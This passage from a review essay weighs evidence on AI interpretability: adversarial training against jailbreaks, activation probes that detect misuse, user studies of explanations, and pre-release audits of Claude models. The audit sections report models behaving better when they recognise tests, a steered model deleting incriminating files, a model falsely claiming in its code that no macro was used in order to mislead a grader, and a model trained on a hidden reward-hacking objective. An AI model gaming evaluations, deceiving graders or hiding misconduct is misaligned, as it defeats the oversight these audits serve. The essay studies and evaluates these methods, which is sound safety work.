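Suppose there are 150,000 values, the average size of a gradient is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.01. The shift is then 15, which could easily be enough to change the answer, although no single pixel has changed visibly. A network can resist such attacks by reducing the sum of the gradients' sizes. This discourages the small gradients scattered over the background, and a map with fewer of them looks cleaner.

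The messy map of an ordinary network may therefore be accurate. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence for this in 2019. They altered images so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to people. New networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on normal photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that people can't see but that carry real information about what cats look like.

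Casper concluded that image networks use many features that are useful but have no intuitive description. If so, people will not be able to understand such a network through familiar concepts, however good their tools are. Preetum Nakkiran did produce image alterations that fooled one network but not others trained identically, and these seem to be plain errors rather than useful features. But Nakkiran had to design the alterations specifically to have that property.

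Another explanation is that networks are easy to fool because of superposition, where they pack many features into few neurons. Casper doubted this because deep, narrow networks have proved more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. A reader replied that the theory doesn't imply more superposition in narrow networks if the total number of neurons is the same. The disagreement is unresolved and depends partly on whether superposition describes a layer or a whole network.

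None of this transfers easily to language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change every word by an invisible amount, and a map over words can't show the outline of an object. In 2024, Bereska listed how these links scale to large language models as an open question. Even for images, adversarial training replaces the network with a more readable one that is usually somewhat less accurate on normal photographs. That could be worthwhile for a developer, but it doesn't explain the original network.

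Casper's other links are more practical. A researcher who understands a network should be able to design an attack on it, so attacks are a good test of an explanation. People can also learn about a network from an attack they can describe, as they did from the pictures in the trojan benchmark. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that testers would never find, both fields may have to work on its internals instead.

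### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training does this by letting the attacker alter the model's activations instead of its input. *Defending against unforeseen failure modes with latent adversarial training*, by Casper and others, is among the work that introduced it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a version for harmful requests:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

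Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns the prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns activations into an answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give the answer in question. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ more likely and the harmless answer $y$ less likely. In this version it takes 16 steps to do so.
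2. The developer adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model prefers the harmless answer despite the change.

Activations may represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so one change to the activations might stand in for many differently worded jailbreaks. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives this as the reason why training on altered activations may have a longer-lasting effect than training on altered inputs. However, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on altered activations needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. That paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples when the training targets general personality traits instead of particular harms.

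In latent adversarial training, an optimiser finds $\delta$ and the developer trains against it, so nobody has to know what $\delta$ means. The method shows the value of access to a model's internals, but it relies little on any explanation of them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) comes closer to combining interpretability with robustness work, because it uses circuits to guide the attacks. It also found that the defence works best when it covers a stretch at the end of the text and avoids the last few layers.

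### Probes that detect misuse

Probes have had the most practical success of the methods that draw on both fields. Developers usually detect misuse by having a second language model read the conversation, which takes a lot of computation. A probe takes much less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

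Earlier work at Anthropic had found linear probes about as good as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. By 2026, on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the safeguards, a probe nearly matched a classifier that Cunningham's team had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did raise more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two worked better than either, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, a probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier:

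| Anthropic's safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

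The cost saving is beyond doubt, but security may not have improved. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a rate of anything from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. The attackers' targets and payments also changed between some of the tests.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts. A simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, because it averaged its score over the whole text, which diluted the harmful part. Probes that based their score on the most suspicious stretch missed only a few per cent.

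Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They write that one probe beat every language model they tried, but in their detailed results its error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did beat the smallest model, Flash Lite. Passing only uncertain cases from a probe to Flash gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The work led Google to deploy probes in Gemini, but it did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

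Alfano and colleagues report the largest advantage in accuracy. Their probe carries information forward from token to token, and they trained it on more than a million labelled passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large open model that read the same conversations, and set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set:

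| What the monitor flagged | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe is much better at locating the harm, which is useful if the system is supposed to step in at the right moment and let a polite refusal through. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether to investigate a conversation at all. The language models did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were acceptable. Kimi K3 also had only a written policy, while the probe had specialised training, so Anthropic's comparison with a trained classifier is fairer. The probe slowed text generation by only 0.6% with a dedicated extra processor and 4.8% without one.

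Interpretability's share of the credit for this is debatable. The probes grew out of research on what activations represent, and some of the people who built them work in interpretability. They succeed when judged on tasks outside the field, but they output only a score, which does little for anyone who wants an explanation of what the model is doing.

### Citations, opinions and head counts

Results from individual projects can't show what a whole field has contributed. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines what interpretability has contributed to research on language processing. The researchers built a graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

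In the citation graph, a random 2023 paper on interpretability and analysis had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. Over a third of the papers in other areas that drew heavily on the subfield's best-known work proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers in other areas were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, and the most influential models and data sets apparently owed little to the subfield.

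The survey supports the same conclusion. All but five respondents considered the work important, and most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Interpretability researchers may know the field's weaknesses better, or outsiders may read only its best papers.

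This is decent evidence that other researchers use the field's ideas, which counts against the claim that the field has had no influence. It is much weaker evidence about safety or priorities. Mosbach and colleagues counted studies of models' limitations and robustness as part of the subfield, so their figures don't separate the two fields. They also left out machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. One respondent complained of being asked whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money.

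Surveys on safety priorities can ask experts to make this comparison directly. Their answers are still opinions, and the gap between insiders and outsiders in Mosbach's survey suggests that the results would depend on whom the organisers invited. Hendrycks's ratings of research areas have the same limitation and come from far fewer people.

Staffing estimates, such as Shallow Review's figure of 100–200 full-time researchers on reverse engineering, measure effort and not what it achieved. They become useful in combination with a view about returns. Suppose the value of a field with $n$ researchers grows as $k \ln n$, where $k$ reflects how promising the field is. One more person then adds about

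$$\frac{k}{n}$$

A field with 150 people would need a $k$ three times as large as a field with 50 for the next recruit to be equally valuable in either. Hendrycks and the field's defenders disagree mostly about $k$, but a head count gives only $n$.

### What an equal-effort comparison would need

None of these studies gives interpretability, robustness and alignment researchers the same resources and the same problem. Chen and colleagues come closest, because their agents all had the same computing budget and were scored the same way. But the agents could use any kind of method, so the experiment compared agents with people rather than one field with another.

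Their set-up could be adapted. One group of agents or researchers would be allowed to change only the training data and objectives, another would also be able to read and edit activations, and both would have the same hours and computing power. The organisers would have to settle several things in advance:

- **A shared outcome.** Alignment methods mostly repair models, while many interpretability methods find faults. The score should therefore be something both serve, such as how much harmful behaviour remains in the finished model.
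- **Unfamiliar failures.** Some should have no benchmark that the participants could optimise, or the comparison would leave out the cases for which people most want interpretability.
- **Attackers who adapt.** They should be able to study each repaired model before the final score.
- **Inherited tools.** Someone has to decide whether a group that uses an existing sparse autoencoder must pay for its training.

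A trial with two groups of 28 human researchers working for eight hours would cost a modest \$67,200 at the \$150 an hour that Chen's team paid. In eight hours, though, they could only apply existing tools. Such a trial could help a safety team decide whom to hire next, but it couldn't assess the research Bau and Gao are defending, which might take a decade to produce useful results.

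## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Researchers can test whether explanations help users without waiting a decade for results. They can show the explanations to some doctors, loan officers or customers, withhold them from others, and compare the two groups' decisions. Most papers that introduce an explanation method do not include such a test.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

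Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 22% included a study with users, but only 23% of those, or about 5% of all the papers, involved specialists in the relevant field. Purely anecdotal papers became less common over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

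Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a far lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainability in a large database, searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human evaluation, and read the 253 that matched. Of these, 128 had tested a method on people. The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out "user study", a common term for such tests. The 11% in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey is more believable.

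The tests were often weak, too. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many papers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative.

### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

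$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant.

People who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in one sense they understood the model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had seen an eight-feature model without its formula. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

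The researchers also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds \$700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is absurd for an apartment that size. Participants who could see a formula corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction, although they might have been expected to catch the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

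The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed the odd layout. If so, the problem is easy to fix, though they tested only lay people and one simple kind of model.

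### Teams of people and AI

Earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they tabulated, the AI system was more accurate alone than when working with a person. Anything that persuaded people to follow the system would therefore have raised their scores.

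Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as a person. In three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On all three tasks, people working with the system were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the recommendation and confidence. Even explanations written by one of the researchers did not help significantly.

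### Over-reliance

The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations led people to over-rely on the system, agreeing with it more often whether or not it was right.

Over-reliance can even look like success. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system is right with probability $a$. If explanations raise agreement by $r$ when it is right and by $w$ when it is wrong, people's accuracy changes by

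$$\Delta = a\,r - (1-a)\,w$$

If a system is right 84% of the time ($a = 0.84$) and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it both when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy rises by 3.4 points, although they are no better at spotting the system's mistakes. An experimenter has to report the two cases separately to tell persuasion from understanding.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, and chose again. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations were the most persuasive kind. With these explanations, people who had no experience of AI switched 77% of the time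 when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. For people with experience, the rates were 51% and 37%.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on them in 45% of cases, and 87% of participants missed an instruction hidden inside one. The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice. The analysis was exploratory, and some subgroups were small.

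Experiments from 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how often people followed the AI system but did not significantly change their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people's answers before and after they read an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 34% when the system was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right.

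*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more favourable results. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

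### The combined evidence

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each result is a standardised difference, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

| Comparison | Participants | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
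| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice. In Bansal's beer task, where individual scores varied by about 6 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be roughly half a percentage point.

Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. These averages cover only right-or-wrong classification tasks, and explanations may still help in some settings and harm in others.

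### Medicine

Explanations are often meant for doctors, who are responsible for decisions that a model may get wrong. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods offered false hope. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show that a model relied on part of a lung without showing which feature there it used. The doctor has to guess, and may assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended testing medical models thoroughly on different groups of patients instead of depending on explanations of single cases.

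Bansal and colleagues cite a study on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with a system that explained its predictions, but the system scored 0.81 by itself. The system helped people substantially, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations rather than the predictions.

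A later study by Lukas-Valentin Herm, which Haag describes, compared types of explanation for classifying medical images. People performed better and reported less mental effort with explanations of why the model had reached its answer than with more elaborate accounts of how it worked. This finding is useful to designers who have already decided to include explanations. Neither study measured effects on patients' health.

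### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most encouraging result comes from people who were trying to learn from an AI system rather than supervise it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that represented ideas behind its plans. They kept directions that carried information missing from human games and could help another AI system choose the right moves.

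Four grandmasters then took part in three stages:

1. They solved chess puzzles chosen to illustrate three or four of the concepts.
2. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
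|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One concept was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle from the first stage, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that would later leave the pawn weak, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing its calculations. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and then solved two of the four new ones.

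In the version published in 2025, the researchers conclude that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24, which is impressive for players with so little left to learn. But the experiment had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters might have improved as much by studying any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves. A comparison with randomly chosen positions would show how much the extracted concepts contributed.

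### Why the results differ

Unlike most users, the grandmasters could check AlphaZero's reasoning by working through the moves, and they had time to study it. A participant judging whether a stranger will drop out of university can't check much and has little reason to spend long on the question.

The task also determines what an explanation could add. If a system is much better than its users, they gain by deferring to it, so an explanation only has to persuade them to do that. Users who are as good as the system gain only by noticing its particular mistakes. The book reviews in Bansal's study were a favourable case, since people working alone correctly judged most of the reviews the system got wrong. Explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong.

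Haag attributes the variation to how well an explanation's format suits the task. The type of explanation made no significant difference overall, although *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which only explanations that showed similar past cases improved performance. Haag's account is plausible, but Haag did not measure suitability, and anyone can blame a failed explanation on a poor fit afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to predict which formats will suit a task before running the experiment.

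Users also differ. In Spillner's study, experience with AI made people harder to mislead but also slightly less willing to accept correct advice. The effect seems to come partly from general scepticism, not only from a better understanding of the explanations.

Finally, researchers measure different things, so the same explanation can pass one test and fail another. The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's output but made it harder for them to correct its mistakes. People's opinions of an explanation are an especially poor substitute for measuring their performance. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher-written explanations found the AI system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet explanations had not significantly improved accuracy.

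### What a legal explanation has to do

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice applied this right in the case of the Austrian mobile customer, and the AI Act adds a related one. These rights apply whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate. Someone in the customer's position needs to find out whether the company used the wrong data and whether there are grounds to object, rather than decide when to overrule a model.

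The small average effect on accuracy therefore doesn't count against the duty, but it doesn't show that current methods fulfil it either. SHAP scores would be a doubtful choice because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can't reliably show whether a higher income would have helped. Counterfactual explanations answer that question directly. They didn't improve accuracy in Haag's analysis (a difference of −0.02), but that matters little here because they serve a purpose other than accuracy.

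A legal explanation also has to be faithful, or the applicant may contest a reason that played no part in the decision. It has to be usable too, and the apartment experiments suggest that disclosing a company's entire formula could make an error in the applicant's file harder to notice. Regulators could test this by planting mistakes in fictional applicants' files and counting how many people find them with each kind of explanation.

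## What interpretability has added to audits and monitoring

Before releasing a model, safety teams at AI companies want to know whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. After an incident, they want to know why it acted as it did. The strongest claims that interpretability is useful come from work on these questions. Most of the evidence comes from the models' developers, mainly Anthropic, so it matters who else has checked each result. It also matters whether someone could have reached the result just by reading what the model wrote.

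### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models partly with "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan will soon expose its misconduct, and that it can delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model took no misaligned action on any of 100 such prompts, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so on about 11%. But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

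The researchers first looked for changes inside the model by training a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and comparing an early version of the model with the finished one. On the honeypots and similar tests, several of the features whose activity had increased the most were about fake or fictional content. One of them promoted words such as "fraud" and "suspicious".

To find out whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from simple subtractions, such as

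$$v = h(\text{"The following is a fictional scenario."}) - h(\text{"The following is a real scenario."})$$

where $h$ is the activation at the end of the sentence. They ran the experiment on three sets of tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Sonnet 4 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
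| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered the honeypot answers with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the autoencoder features but a weaker one for the four subtracted directions, because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features.

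The experiment doesn't establish that 8% is the model's true rate of misalignment, though people sometimes describe it that way. The figure is roughly the highest result from 14 steering directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%. The researchers had also adjusted the steering to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. Even taken alone, 8 misaligned answers out of 100 are compatible with a rate from about 4% to 15%. Anthropic also acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered transcript, the model deleted the incriminating files without writing anything about the decision, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour.

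Anthropic concludes, more modestly, that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on steering. The researchers collected 1,000 ordinary answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, activity in four of the features predicted which answers were misaligned slightly better than chance.

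Researchers could tell without interpretability that the model recognised tests, because it mentioned them in its written output. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an early version mentioned being tested in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit, noticed that the model was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning referred to a test, and could not rule out that this had lowered the model's measured rate of deception.

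Steering let the researchers reduce the suspicion without changing the prompt. Making the prompts more realistic would be a simpler test of the same idea, but it may also change how tempting the situation is. Nanda noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering also worked better than more complex methods. The audit is therefore a better argument for access to activations than for sparse autoencoders.

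AISI and Apollo reported on the model's behaviour but not on the steering, so their findings do not confirm that part of the audit. Researchers could check such steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes creating such models by training them to act differently when they are being evaluated. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, another outside commentator, thezvi, doubts that test recognition is the main reason for the model's better scores, because the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

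### How a natural language autoencoder works

A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder still has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description in ordinary English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. An NLA works as follows:

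1. The researchers copy an activation $h$ from the model they are studying.
2. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an activation $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$. The reconstructor learns to turn the descriptions into better copies of $h$, while the verbaliser learns to favour descriptions that lead to a small error.

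The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts. They then trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

The researchers measured success by the share of the variation in activations that the copies reproduce:

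$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Training on summaries brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the rest of the training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

Training doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The score fell only a little, so most of the information evidently lies in what the words mean.

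They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. For the couplet about grabbing a carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout a description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. When they steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two results, it switched to a rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is reasonable evidence of a causal link, although an accurate account of the model's plan should probably have allowed more reliable control.

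### What the method found in Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such cases, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the answer began. In the Russian case, they mentioned it even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

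The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing of the cases because the training data confirm the explanation independently of the NLA. But an engineer who saw the fault could also have thought to search the training data directly for prompts whose answers were in a different language.

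Another case concerned possible deception. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis, which traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer, also found that the model relied more on its own earlier calculation than on the tool.

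In training, a later model called Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its code. Anyone who read the code could have spotted the false line. The NLA's descriptions also referred to misleading a grader, which the model had not mentioned in its output. This possible motive is more interesting than the false line but much harder to verify.

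Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The website Noqta gives rates of about 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations that users agreed to share.

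The lower rates mean little, because checking 50 descriptions gives 50 chances of a false alarm. If each had only a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the share of transcripts flagged would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

The researchers used the 4% rate they found in transcripts of Anthropic's own coding work as a rough noise floor. The higher rates stand out from it, but a model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without believing that bad behaviour would have no consequences.

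Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use, and it rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts tended to lower it, although several of those differences could be due to chance. On a test involving blackmail, however, the NLA missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. Most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of the answer, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the relevant words didn't mention the suspicions.

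Simpler methods might also have worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, and that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test could also work. They prefer NLAs to asking because a model can draw new conclusions when it rereads a whole transcript, and a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to distrust the model's answer, but they don't apply to the probe.

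### Investigating a hidden objective

The clearest comparison of interpretability with other tools used the auditing game's model, which had a hidden objective. Its designers had invented an Oxford study describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned about the study from fictional documents and then learned to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if it established that the model knew about these biases.

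Noqta reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination of tools. Their features revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's own training did not include the invented documents, although it started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them.

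The agents still failed about six times in seven. If attempts are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

though, as with AuditBench, a real auditor would not know which report was right.

Searching the training data worked better in one condition. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, they often found the study almost at once, and the NLA gave no further benefit. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA then helped. A developer who has the data and looks in the right place may therefore not need an NLA. Outside auditors would benefit more, since they often can't see the training data, but they would need access to the model's activations.

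The test also gave the NLA an advantage it would not have in a real audit. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work on the same model had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer referred to some of the model's odd habits but not to reward models. In the main experiment, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

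### Invented content and cost

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Further training did not make false claims less common, and the writing became worse.

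Researchers can catch these errors by reading the prompt, but they can't check a claim about what the model was "thinking" that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer what a model would plausibly think in the situation and write that down, even if the activation contained nothing of the kind. A recurring theme could be the same plausible guess repeated. The team therefore treats descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. The verbaliser may also be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a trojan may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

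Cost limits the method as well. At about 500 tokens for each activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5 \text{ million tokens}$$

of text, and many transcripts from agents are longer than that. The probes that companies use to detect misuse cost far less, so they can run on every conversation.

### Monitors and incident investigations

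In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly. If a model puts less of its reasoning into readable text, people who read only the text will miss more, and even imperfect evidence from its activations will become more valuable.

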